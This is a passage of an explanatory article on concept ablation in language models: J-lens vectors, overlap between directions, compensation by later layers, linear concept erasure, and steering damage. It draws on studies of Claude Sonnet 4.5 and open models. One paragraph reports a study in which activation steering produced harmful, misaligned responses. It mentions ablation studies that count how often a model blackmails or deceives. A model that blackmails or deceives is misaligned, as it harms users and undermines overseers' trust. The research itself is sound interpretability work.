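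Ranking by dot product also favours long vectors, since doubling a vector's length doubles its score. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests this may be why English words are prominent in the readouts, because common tokens may have larger unembedding vectors. If so, ablating the top ten would remove English words more readily than equally active words in other languages. Ranking with unit vectors, which the ablation already uses, would avoid the problem.

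A researcher can also fix the directions in advance for all inputs. *JLence* tried this on Gemma-2-9b, using the 40 axes along which the J-lens vectors vary most. Removing them lowered its measure of multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 31.8%. On automatic tasks, the loss was 17.4% with the J-lens axes removed and 42.9% with the random subspace removed. A fixed set removes the same 40 dimensions from every activation, whatever concepts are active, so it can hardly be specific to the reasoning on a given prompt. In the Qwen models, *JLence* instead chose the active vectors separately at each position, and again found no selective loss of reasoning. Better selection may therefore be necessary for a specific effect but not sufficient in models of this size.

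Another response to overlap is to remove less where the evidence for the concept is weak. Fereidouni and colleagues do this for individual units and sparse-autoencoder features. From labelled examples, they estimate how likely each activation value is under each concept. Assuming all concepts are equally likely beforehand, they calculate the probability π that the observed value came from the target concept, and multiply the value by 1 − π. In effect, π is an α that varies with the input. With four concepts, a value that is four times as likely under the target as under each of the other three has π = 4/7, so the method removes 57% of it. A value that is equally likely under all four still loses 25%, so the method also weakens units that carry no information about the target.

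Fereidouni and colleagues found that, across the methods they compared, partial suppression usually removed the target concept more precisely than setting the units to zero. They measured precision as the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. Their varying method also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, less than any other they tested. But it requires labelled examples of every concept it is meant to spare. These are easier to collect for parts of speech or news topics than for the unspoken concepts that make J-lens ablation interesting.

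### Removing the thought and the word together

Even a vector with no close neighbours may represent both thinking of France and preparing to say "France". If ablating it changes the answer, we can't tell which of the two the model has lost.

There is good evidence that J-lens vectors do more than push words into the output. When Gurnee and colleagues added the vector for "lightning" to the activations on a user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, its reply named lightning at the appropriate point and not earlier. They also found sparse-autoencoder features that closely match a J-lens vector but are active where the model isn't about to write the word. One such feature points towards "limit" and responds to phrases like "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". Other features match just as sharply but are active just before the word they promote. Gurnee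 and colleagues call these "motor" features, and a single J-lens vector may overlap with both kinds.

The two functions separate most clearly in their experiment on naming and avoiding a concept, where the effect of ablation depended on the layer. The experiment adapts a psychology test in which people must either use or avoid a word they have been primed with. Psychologists take successful avoidance as a sign of conscious processing, because people can produce a primed word without being aware of it but need to know what the word is to avoid it.

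Gurnee and colleagues kept only items on which the unmodified model did both tasks well. It had to give the implied concept, such as France in the sentence about croissants and the Louvre, a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. Sixty-three items met this standard, and ablating the implied concept's vector affected them as follows:

| Layers ablated | Asked to name the concept | Asked to avoid it |
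|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | Naming largely intact | Failures rose about fivefold |
| 75–92% | Concept less likely | Concept even less likely than before |

The late-layer results are what one would expect if ablation removed the intention to say a word. Ablation even seems to improve performance on the avoidance question, but presumably only because the model can no longer make the mistake of saying the word.

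Gurnee and colleagues interpret the rise in failures after early ablation as a sign that the model has lost a means of holding the word back. But the rise is given as a ratio, and the way the items were selected is compatible with very different absolute rates. For example, failures could have risen from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

The selection also creates a statistical risk. If researchers keep only items on which a model did well, almost any disturbance will lower its average score, because some of the good scores were partly luck. The control perturbation, which targeted another concept from the same category, such as a different country, was meant to check for this. Gurnee and colleagues report that it slightly increased "avoidance rates", though significantly less than ablating the implied concept did. They may mean avoidance failures, since they compare this increase with the larger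 one from ablating the implied concept. Taken literally, the phrase means that the model avoided the implied concept slightly more often, which is the opposite of the main result. On either reading the control's effect was much smaller, so a general disturbance of this size doesn't explain the main result.

Overlap between the two countries' vectors could also easily explain a small rise in failures under the control. If the other country's vector has a cosine of 0.3 with "France", a perturbation along it changes the reading of "France" 30% as much as an equal perturbation along "France" itself. The control would then slightly weaken the implied concept too, so the comparison would understate how specific the main effect is.

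The experiment suggests that how often a model says a word is not a reliable test of whether an ablation removed the thought. If the ablated model says the word less often, the cause may be a late-layer effect on speech. If it says the word more often, the ablation may still have worked, by removing the representation that had kept the word out of the answer. An ablation over the whole workspace could have both effects and leave the word about as likely as before. Gurnee and colleagues tested the early and late ranges separately, so the size of any cancellation is unknown.

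Restricting an ablation to early workspace layers seems sensible when the claim concerns thought rather than speech, but it probably increases the risk of removing neighbouring concepts, because the J-lens vectors occupy fewer dimensions there than in later layers. The boundary between thought and speech also isn't sharp. Gurnee and colleagues set the end of the workspace after looking at the data, admit that they have no principled definition of the difference, and note that next-token predictions sometimes also appear in the middle layers.

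### Sparing the likely next words

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space as a whole, they took a different precaution and exempted the unmodified run's ten most likely next tokens from ablation. On the spider prompt, this rule would exempt "8" and probably several other numbers, but "spider" could still be ablated.

Protecting a token's vector from ablation doesn't protect its reading. If w is the vector for "8" and the procedure ablates another vector v that overlaps with it, the reading of "8" still changes by −α(v·h)(v·w). In the example at the start of this section, the reading of w would still fall from 2 to 1.28 if w were on the protected list. A stricter method would ablate only the part of v that is perpendicular to w. This would keep the reading of w at exactly 2, but it would leave whatever the two vectors share. Gurnee and colleagues don't describe such a step.

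The rule also protects individual tokens, but a model can represent one answer through several tokens. "Eight" and "8" are different tokens, as are a word's singular and plural forms and its translations. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens also shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". If only the Chinese word were among the ten most likely next tokens, the rule would spare its vector but allow the ablation of the English vectors on which the answer depends. Those English vectors may be a real intermediate step, as Gurnee and colleagues think. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests that words for the same thing in different languages may have similar vectors, in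 which case the ablation would also weaken the Chinese answer directly.

The rule also doesn't protect words that the model plans to say later, because the list covers only the next token, while the J-lens vectors reflect effects on all later tokens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continues with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line, but the word is unlikely to be among the ten candidates for that line's first word, so it can still be ablated. It is hard to say whether this removes a thought or a word, because the planned word comes at the end of the line but also shapes what comes before it. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light". Sonnet writing was among the tasks that got worse the most when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, and some of that loss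 may come from deleting planned rhymes.

The precaution can also exempt too many vectors. A token can rank tenth with a tiny probability, and its vector is then exempt even though the model was very unlikely to output it. More seriously, the concept being tested may be a likely next word. When the model is asked which country the sentence about croissants describes, "France" is its top answer, so the rule would prevent the ablation of "France" at that position. "France" might also be among the top ten when the model is trying to avoid it, since a probability well below 15% can be enough. The rule suits experiments that suppress many concepts at once to test what the model can still do. It is less suited to testing a claim about one concept that is also close to the output, because it could exempt the vector the experiment needs to remove.

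In their comparison of lenses, Gurnee and colleagues protected a position instead of a list of tokens. For the rhyming prompts, they ablated the planned word's vector everywhere except at the target position. This keeps the ablation from blocking the word where the model should produce it, and it works for synonyms and translations too. But it requires knowing in advance where the word will appear, which is easy for the end of a rhyming line and much harder in a free-form answer.

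## How a concept can survive its own ablation

An ablation can also fail by removing too little. The direction disappears, but the model keeps the concept in another form and continues to use it. Related words are the simplest case. Suppose an activation contains one unit each of "spider" and "arachnid", whose vectors have a cosine of 0.5. The reading of "arachnid" is then 1.5, and fully ablating "spider" lowers it to 0.75. That may still be enough for a later layer to compute the number of legs. Words without their own J-lens vector, such as "photosynthesis", are even harder to remove.

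### The part outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues split each of their "Tell me about [concept]" vectors into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Removing all of it from an activation that consisted of the concept vector would reduce the component along that vector by 6–7%.

The small J-space component of a concept matters far more for naming it than the larger remainder does. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another and counted how often the replacement reached the model's top five outputs. It did so on 88% of trials when they swapped the plain J-lens vectors, 59% when they swapped the J-space components, and 5% when they swapped the remainders. They had rescaled all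 these changes to the same size, although the remainder is naturally almost four times as long as the J-space component. But in a related experiment, the model still rarely reported the concept when they injected the remainder at several times the strength.

Other tasks don't need the J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout during both tasks, so you couldn't tell from the readout alone which task depended on the J-space representation. Results were similar across eight passages.

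Gurnee and colleagues found the same split with line lengths. In one passage, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's reported line length from 46 to 65, but the model still broke its own lines at the same width. To do this, it must have some representation of length that the swap didn't change.

### How clamping detects a rewritten concept

When swapping the remainder does change an answer, later layers may have used the remainder directly. Or an intermediate layer may have read the remainder and written the new concept into the J-space, which then changed the answer. Clamping distinguishes these routes:

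1. Run the model normally and record the coordinates c of the concept's J-lens vectors at every layer and position.
2. Run it again with the remainder swapped, and let the change spread through the later layers.
3. Repeat the swap, but restore the recorded coordinates at every layer and position. If V contains the J-lens vectors as columns, this means replacing h with h + V(c − V†h).
4. Compare the results. Any effect that disappears under clamping depended on a change in those coordinates, while any effect that remains took another route.

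For example, suppose the swap changes the remainder by 4 units and a later layer copies a quarter of this change, or 1 unit, into the J-space. The answer's score rises by 1 for each unit in the J-space and by 0.05 for each unit in the remainder, so the total effect is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Clamping blocks the copied part and leaves 0.2, so five-sixths of the effect came from rewriting.

In the naming experiment, clamping reduced the remainder's success rate from 5% to zero. On the 90 two-step prompts, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, or from about 25 prompts to five. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the clamped rate runs from about 2% to 12%. Gurnee and colleagues clamped the tokens in the concept's J-space component as well as the token that names it. A synonym outside that set could still have carried the concept, so even the 6% rate may not be an effect of the remainder alone.

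This is good evidence that the model can use the remainder to change what is in the J-space. So after an ablation at a single layer, later layers may rebuild the concept from the remainder. Holding the ablated coordinates at zero through all later layers would prevent this in those coordinates.

But the clamping result doesn't show whether the remainder could support the answer alone. In the clamped run, the J-space still represented the original concept at its normal strength, and the swapped remainder competed with it. After "spider" is ablated, the remainder still encodes spiders and nothing in the J-space contradicts it, so the remainder might preserve the answer more often than the 6% suggests. Testing this would require holding the J-space component at zero and counting how many original answers survive.

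### How later layers compensate

Later layers can also restore an answer after an ablation by changing their own contributions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the answer's score. The direct effect is the change in score when everything else in the network keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers.

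In the middle layers, that response restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablating a layer that directly contributes 10 points might therefore lower the score by only 3, and a researcher who looked only at that drop would badly underestimate the layer's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes. Sometimes a later attention layer compensated, as when layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was ablated. The second cause was in the late MLP layers, which process each token position separately. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses can raise the score of the same answer without restoring the missing concept.

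These experiments removed the output of whole layers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether models repair the loss of individual features in the same way. The 70% figure therefore can't be used to correct J-lens ablations.

Some compensation happens even without an ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of the seven open model families examined. The average cosine between these contributions was about −0.2, which means that the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier layer's contribution if the two are equally long. The strength of the correction also adjusts to the size of the earlier contribution.

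For some directions, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer fully reversed changes. Suppose a concept's component is 10 and the next layer subtracts 10. If an ablation has already reduced the component to zero, that layer subtracts nothing, so the component ends up at zero with or without the ablation. Later layers then receive the same value along this direction in both cases, even if the layer that reversed the change also used the concept for something else.

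Attention can also bring the concept back from positions that the ablation didn't cover. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 1% of the attention heads in the workspace layers seem to specialize in relaying J-space content between positions. Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it. Ablating a concept only where its J-lens reading is strongest may therefore leave copies at other positions that these heads can relay.

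### What linear erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure starts from labelled examples rather than from a single word's direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) tested whether a language model uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, by removing it from the model's activations and measuring the change in behaviour. It found that even if a classifier can read a property from the activations, this doesn't show that the model uses it.

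Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what is left. Each round can leave much of the information about the property in place. Suppose the average activations with and without the property differ by (1, 1), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the classifier uses only the first. Removing the first coordinate leaves a difference of (0, 1), which another classifier can detect.

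*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that avoids this repetition. It rests on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. For a concept that is either present or absent, let d be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ is invertible, the edited activation is

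h′ = h − s·d, where s = dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Like the ablation of a J-lens vector, this edit subtracts a multiple of one direction. But the amount it subtracts depends on a measurement along a different direction, Σ⁻¹d, which accounts for correlations between the activation's dimensions. Of all affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

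In practice, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. The layer where part of speech appeared to matter most also depended on the method. INLP had its largest effect on the model's predictions at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11.

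The theorem also explains why a concept is likely to remain detectable after J-lens ablation. Fully ablating a unit vector v changes the difference between the averages from d to d − (v·d)v, which is zero only if v points along d. Gurnee and colleagues' concept vectors are rough estimates of d, and 93% of their variance lies outside the J-space, so a linear classifier could probably still detect the concept even if its entire J-space component were removed.

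LEACE's guarantee is also limited, because it covers only linear classifiers. If a component is +3 or −3 equally often when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent, its average is 0 in both cases, but squaring it reveals the concept. A transformer's MLP layers are nonlinear and could use such a pattern.

The guarantee also applies only to the activations used to fit the eraser, which may differ from those on new text. Later layers can make the concept linearly readable again, and erasing it at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. *LEACE* therefore fits a separate eraser at each layer, using activations computed with the earlier erasers already applied. Erasers fitted independently on the unmodified model might not remove the concept completely when applied together.

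A successful erasure also doesn't show that the rest of the model is unharmed, and methods that pass the same linear test can do very different amounts of damage. When LEACE removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that can provide the same linear guarantee, raised it to 3.24. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

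A concept can also remain readable within particular kinds of text. Suppose that 80% of evaluation prompts involve code but only 20% of other prompts do, and that one component of the activation has these values after erasure:

| | Evaluation prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Involves code | 3 | 0 |
| Doesn't involve code | 8 | 5 |

Evaluation prompts and other prompts both average 4, so the overall averages don't distinguish them. But within each row, the evaluation prompts score 3 points higher. A later layer could recover the concept perfectly by using information from another token position about whether the prompt involves code.

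He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a yes-or-no concept is associated with a yes-or-no task label, no edit to a representation can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group without also removing all linear information about the task. When they tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes, information about the supposedly erased attribute remained within groups in all four models. Their own variant, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages within each group, which leaves the concept partly predictable from the task. Another variant, SPLINCE, keeps the overall guarantee and preserves the task information, so by the same theorem it must leak some information about the concept within groups. Although the experiments used image models, the theorem doesn't depend on the type of model.

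### Why the lens can't confirm the removal

Fully ablating "spider" brings its J-lens score to zero by construction, even if the vector has nothing to do with spiders. A low score confirms that the researcher implemented the formula correctly, but it doesn't show that the model lost the concept.

The same circularity affects other methods. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe (a classifier trained on activations) must perform exactly at chance if a researcher fits and tests it on the data used to fit LEACE. That result is therefore no evidence of how a probe would perform on new data.

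A J-lens reading at a later, unablated layer is more informative. If "spider" reappears there, the model has probably written it again. If it doesn't, the concept may still be present outside the J-space.

A test of whether the concept has been removed must not depend on the ablated vector. One option is to train a new probe on the ablated activations, using texts that imply the concept in different words, and test it on texts it hasn't seen. A probe trained before the ablation could fail just because it relied on the missing direction. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still present, though the model may not use it. Even if it fails, a more flexible classifier might succeed.

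A behavioural test asks for something that depends on the concept without naming it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested methods that erase knowledge permanently by editing a model's weights, and found that the format of the question matters. After one of these methods, RMU, was used to erase a topic from Gemma-2-2B-it, the model correctly answered 7.3% of open questions about that topic, on average across topics. On multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 43.4%. The model had largely stopped producing the answers but could still recognize many of them.

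Suslik and colleagues also retrained the edited models on a few paragraphs about the erased topic. With earlier methods, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned to 70–76%. They suspected that part of the knowledge had survived in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Their method, EMBER, finds features shared by the embeddings of related tokens and subtracts those that belong to the topic. When EMBER was combined with edits to the MLP layers, accuracy after retraining reached only 35%. Retraining can also teach new facts, so the recovered accuracy doesn't measure surviving knowledge alone. But the large difference under the same test suggests that the embeddings had helped the model recover.

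Ablation in the workspace layers does not change the embeddings. The word "webs" in the spider prompt may therefore bring some information about spiders into the model before the ablation begins, and some of that information may lie outside the ablated direction. This is an extrapolation from EMBER, which changes weights, while J-lens ablation changes activations.

### When nothing changes after an ablation

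A model that uses the concept "spider" to reach the answer "8" may still give that answer after the concept is ablated. Inferring from the unchanged answer that the model never used the concept is sound only if the ablation removed it completely and nothing compensated for the loss. *Amnesic Probing* relies on a similar inference. The INLP results for parts of speech show that removal can be incomplete, and the Hydra effect shows that the model can compensate.

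A model can depend entirely on a component and still show no effect when that component is removed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where f is a backup for x. The backup is zero when x has its normal value, and takes on that value when x is set to zero. The output is the same in both cases, although x produced all of it in the normal run.

A null result is more informative when the same intervention changes another answer that depends on the concept. The swap from "Spanish" to "French" clearly worked, because it changed which famous author the model named. The model still continued the passage in Spanish, which is good evidence that writing in Spanish doesn't depend on that J-lens vector, but not that the model ignores the passage's language.

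Measuring the direct effect instead would avoid compensation, because the rest of the network stays fixed. But "spider" is an intermediate step that should affect the answer through later layers that retrieve the number of legs, and holding those layers fixed blocks this route too. The direct effect on "8" could therefore be close to zero even if the model relied on "spider" completely.

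## Why strong ablation damages more than its target

When a concept survives its ablation, researchers can remove more by raising α, adding directions or covering more layers. This often increases the side effects faster than the intended effect, because a network's response isn't proportional to the size of the change.

The J-lens describes only the beginning of that response. Take the score of some output token, and let a be the activation's component along the ablated direction v. Ablating a fraction α changes the score by approximately

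−α·a·g + ½·α²·a²·κ

where g is the slope of the score along v, and κ (kappa) is its curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. A J-lens vector averages slopes over many texts and contains no information about curvature. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the averaged vector is exactly the steepest direction for raising a token's score across contexts, but only to first order, which means for very small steps.

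Curvature can harm tokens that seem unrelated to v. Suppose that a = 4, the target token has a slope of 1 and no curvature, and a second token has no slope and a curvature of −0.5 (made-up numbers). The target loses 4α and the second token loses 4α². At α = 0.25, the second token loses a quarter as much as the target. At α = 1 they lose the same amount, and at α = 2 the second token loses twice as much. A researcher who looked only at slopes would expect no effect on the second token.

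The KL divergence grows faster than α even when the tokens' scores change linearly with α. For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the scores, so doubling every change quadruples the divergence. With two equally likely tokens, moving their scores apart by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005, and 0.4 gives 0.020. A fourfold rise after doubling α is therefore not evidence of disproportionate damage.

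### Normalization strengthens what is left

Transformers normally divide the residual stream vector by its length, up to a constant, before each attention or MLP layer, so the layer's input depends on the vector's direction and not its length. If an activation has length 10 and a component of 6 along v, full ablation leaves a vector of length √(100 − 36) = 8. After rescaling, everything perpendicular to v is 10/8 = 1.25 times as large in the next layer's input as it would be without ablation.

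Anthropic describes its ablation of the J-space as leaving everything else alone. That is true of the residual stream at the ablated layer, but the next layer reads a rescaled copy, in which everything else has changed too.

A uniform 25% increase keeps the other concepts in the same order, but it can still change how attention is distributed, because attention multiplies a reading at one position by a reading at another. If the ablation covers both positions and v did not contribute to the attention score between them, that score rises by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. A position that scored 2 points higher than another now scores about 3.1 points higher, and the ratio of the attention they receive goes from about 7:1 to about 23:1.

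If c is the cosine between the activation and v, the remaining content grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − c²(2α − α²))

In the example, where c is 0.6, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the growth only from 25% to 17%, so a smaller α protects less here than one might expect. At α = 2 the growth disappears, because reversing the component leaves the length unchanged.

The size of the ablated component matters more than α. When the activation has a cosine of 0.1 with the ablated vector, full ablation followed by normalization strengthens the rest of the activation by only 0.5%. If ten ablated vectors together accounted for a tenth of the activation's squared length, which is roughly the largest share of the variance that Gurnee and colleagues found in the J-space, the rest would grow by about 5%. Normalization at a single layer is therefore probably a minor source of damage in most J-lens ablations,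 though the effect can accumulate when an ablation covers many layers.

### Plateaus and sudden switches

A small change to a network's activations can also have almost no effect when a slightly larger one has a big effect. The best evidence from Claude comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured how much the blend had to change to move the activation from 10% to 90% of the way between the two countries. The required change was large in early layers and shrank steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth.

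In the most ambiguous blend, the prompts on average favoured neither country. About halfway through the model, the J-space component had settled close to one country or the other on most prompts, while the rest of the activation was often still in between. By the middle of the workspace, both had settled. Averaging over prompts can hide this behaviour. If ablation at α = 0.5 halves a concept's average effect, it may have halved the effect on every prompt or removed it entirely on half of them.

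Similar behaviour appears in other models when researchers alter activations directly instead of the input. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when the activation after the first layer is moved gradually from one prompt's to another's, the output barely changes within large regions and changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. An ablation that stays within a region may therefore do almost nothing, while a slightly stronger one that crosses a boundary may change many aspects of the output at once.

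In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far an activation can move before later activations change much. They rotated activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction and recorded the change at the second-to-last layer. They found that small rotations had little effect and larger ones caused a steep rise, and they call the flat part an activation plateau. Because a rotation keeps the vector's length constant, this result can't come from the rescaling described above.

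The width of the plateau depended on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built candidate concept directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". A rotation towards one of these directions left the plateau sooner than a rotation towards a mixture of two. They measured an exponent of about 2.3 across six open models. By their formula, this means that a rotation towards an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go about 5% further to leave the plateau. Random directions showed practically no such difference. The 5% difference is small, but it fits a theory in which networks correct small errors while staying sensitive to real concepts.

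Some directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as others, measured by KL divergence, so a step that has little effect along one direction can have a large effect along another. J-lens vectors are probably among the more sensitive directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the workspace layers, the next MLP layer amplifies them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They fed the vectors to the MLP layer in isolation, so the amplification may differ when the vectors are part of a real activation.

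These plateau experiments pushed activations towards new content, while ablation removes content. Plateaus may protect a model less well against removal than against addition, or they may protect it better, because later layers can rebuild a missing concept from what remains.

### Activations that the model never produces

A large step can also move an activation outside the range that occurs in normal use. This happens most clearly when α is above 1, which can push a component far below any value it has in ordinary text. Full ablation can also create unusual combinations. A zero for "spider" is common, and so is an activation that encodes a spider outside the J-space, but the two may never occur together. Later layers would then have had no training on the combination and may not handle it sensibly.

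Most measurements of this kind of damage come from steering, which adds a vector to the activation. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested a range of steering strengths in Pythia-2.8B-SFT, a small open model. A judge scored the output for the presence of the intended concept and, separately, for quality, which combined fluency and instruction following. Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the quality score from 1.01 to 0.25. At strength 4, the concept score had kept rising, but the quality score was 0.04 and the text was no longer coherent.

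Lost coherence can make a behaviour look suppressed. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B answered 313 prompts at several steering strengths, and a response counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent. At strength 1, all 313 responses were coherent and one was misaligned. At strength 3, 63 responses were coherent, and at strength 5, four were. The misalignment rate was therefore near zero at strength 5 because almost all the output was incoherent, not because the model behaved well, as it did at strength 1. In an ablation study that counts how often a model blackmails or deceives, a low count could likewise come from incoherent output.

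The damage depends on the share of token positions steered and the type of question, as well as on the strength. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity and repetition in Gemma 2 2B rose steadily as the researchers steered a larger share of positions. When they steered fewer positions, the best strength at each position tended to be higher. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that quality began to fall at lower strengths for some types of question than for others. An α that is harmless on one set of prompts may therefore do damage on another.

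Steering doesn't always do much damage, though. In the tests of *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), fluency fell only from 4.16 to 3.98 on a five-point scale. A correction for overlap between the steering vectors required larger coefficients, but fluency was still 4.00. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering activations harder reduced fluency sharply, while increasing the model's attention to the instruction reduced it only slightly. This suggests that a large change in behaviour doesn't have to damage the text if the model produces the change through its usual mechanisms.

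These results probably overstate the danger of ablating a single direction. Steering can add any amount of a vector, while ablation with α up to 1 can't remove more than is there. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence broke down sooner and more steeply when steering induced an extreme personality trait than when it suppressed one, though excessive suppression damaged coherence too. Ablation is most comparable to steering when it uses α above 1 or removes many directions at many layers.

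### Suppressing the whole J-space

The largest published J-lens ablation suppressed the ten most active vectors at every position. Its light, medium and heavy versions all used α = 1 but covered different ranges of layers.

Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, with an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, for comparison:

| Result in Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the unablated score, even under heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), finding the odd one out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), classifying sentiment, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) |
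| Well below unablated Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarization, TriviaQA (open trivia questions), two-step reasoning, translation, writing sonnets |
| Substantially more robust with written reasoning than without | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), tested both ways |

They conclude that without its J-space, the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can no longer build an abstract description of the context and generate text from it. The effect on ordinary documents fits this conclusion. At most positions, the ablation changed the next-token prediction much less than it did on the two-step prompts. Where it did disrupt a prediction, the model usually wrote something fluent but generic. In one case, it lost the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

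But all five tasks where performance held up let the model choose among a few answers or find one in the text, and such tasks are insensitive to many kinds of damage. A model that favors the right option by a wide margin can lose much of that margin and still score the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, although large strengths degraded open-ended text.

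*Steering at the Source* likewise found that scores on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, did not reveal the early stages of a breakdown in coherence. Unchanged scores on the first five tasks are therefore weaker evidence that an ablation is selective than they seem.

The MMLU and TriviaQA results suggest the same thing. Both benchmarks rely heavily on factual knowledge, and Gurnee and colleagues count one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need the J-space. Yet the model kept its score on MMLU, where it could recognize the answer, and lost much of its score on TriviaQA, where it had to produce one. Suslik and colleagues found a similar gap after erasing knowledge from a model's weights. Some of the loss on TriviaQA may therefore reflect difficulty producing answers rather than a loss of reasoning.

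On GSM8K, written reasoning made the model more robust to ablation, even though it made the output much longer. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that small errors accumulate in long outputs, since the ablation should then have been more harmful. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If they are right, the same ablation can look gentle when a model reasons in writing and severe when it must answer immediately.

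### Where coherence failed

When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to describe their own experience, they again removed the ten most active directions, but only between 38% and 54% of depth, the first third of the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in more detached and mechanical language. When it wrote stories under the same ablation, an AI grader rated their quality only slightly lower.

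Removing more directions or ablating later layers tended to make the responses less coherent. This makes the results on the fourteen tasks harder to interpret, because the heavier ablations there covered wider ranges of layers. Part of the loss on summaries and sonnets may come from this general loss of coherence, and that part wouldn't be evidence about the J-space's role in reasoning.

As ablation strength increased in Haiku 4.5, the model's writing became less coherent before its descriptions of its experience changed qualitatively. Those descriptions may depend on the J-space as much as Sonnet's do, but this ablation can't show whether they do, because any change large enough to see would come with damaged text.

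### When a small step misses a real effect

An intervention can also be too weak. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of their concept swaps, for example, they got 25 more successes. In most of the failures at normal strength, the model still gave the correct answer for the original concept.

This can happen without any plateau inside the network, because the top answer changes only when another answer's score passes it. Suppose "Paris" leads "Beijing" by 6 points and a swap at α = 1 reduces the lead by 5. The model still answers "Paris". At α = 2, the reduction doubles to 10, so "Beijing" leads by 4. The scores shift in proportion to α, but the answer changes suddenly. Someone who recorded only the answers would miss the effect at α = 1.

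Removing too few directions can also hide an effect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) ablated the concept that a question was about in three open models. In Qwen, 72% of answers survived when a single direction for the concept was ablated and 64% survived when ten were, compared with 97% in a control. Ouro, another of the models, passes its activations through the same layers several times. Ablating the single direction during only the second pass changed none of Ouro's answers, because the later passes rebuilt the concept.

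Removing ten directions during that pass changed answers, so the narrow ablation had understated how much the model relied on the J-space there. But because the wider ablation also removed other content, its effect doesn't show how much of that reliance was on the target concept.

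## How to design and read an alpha sweep

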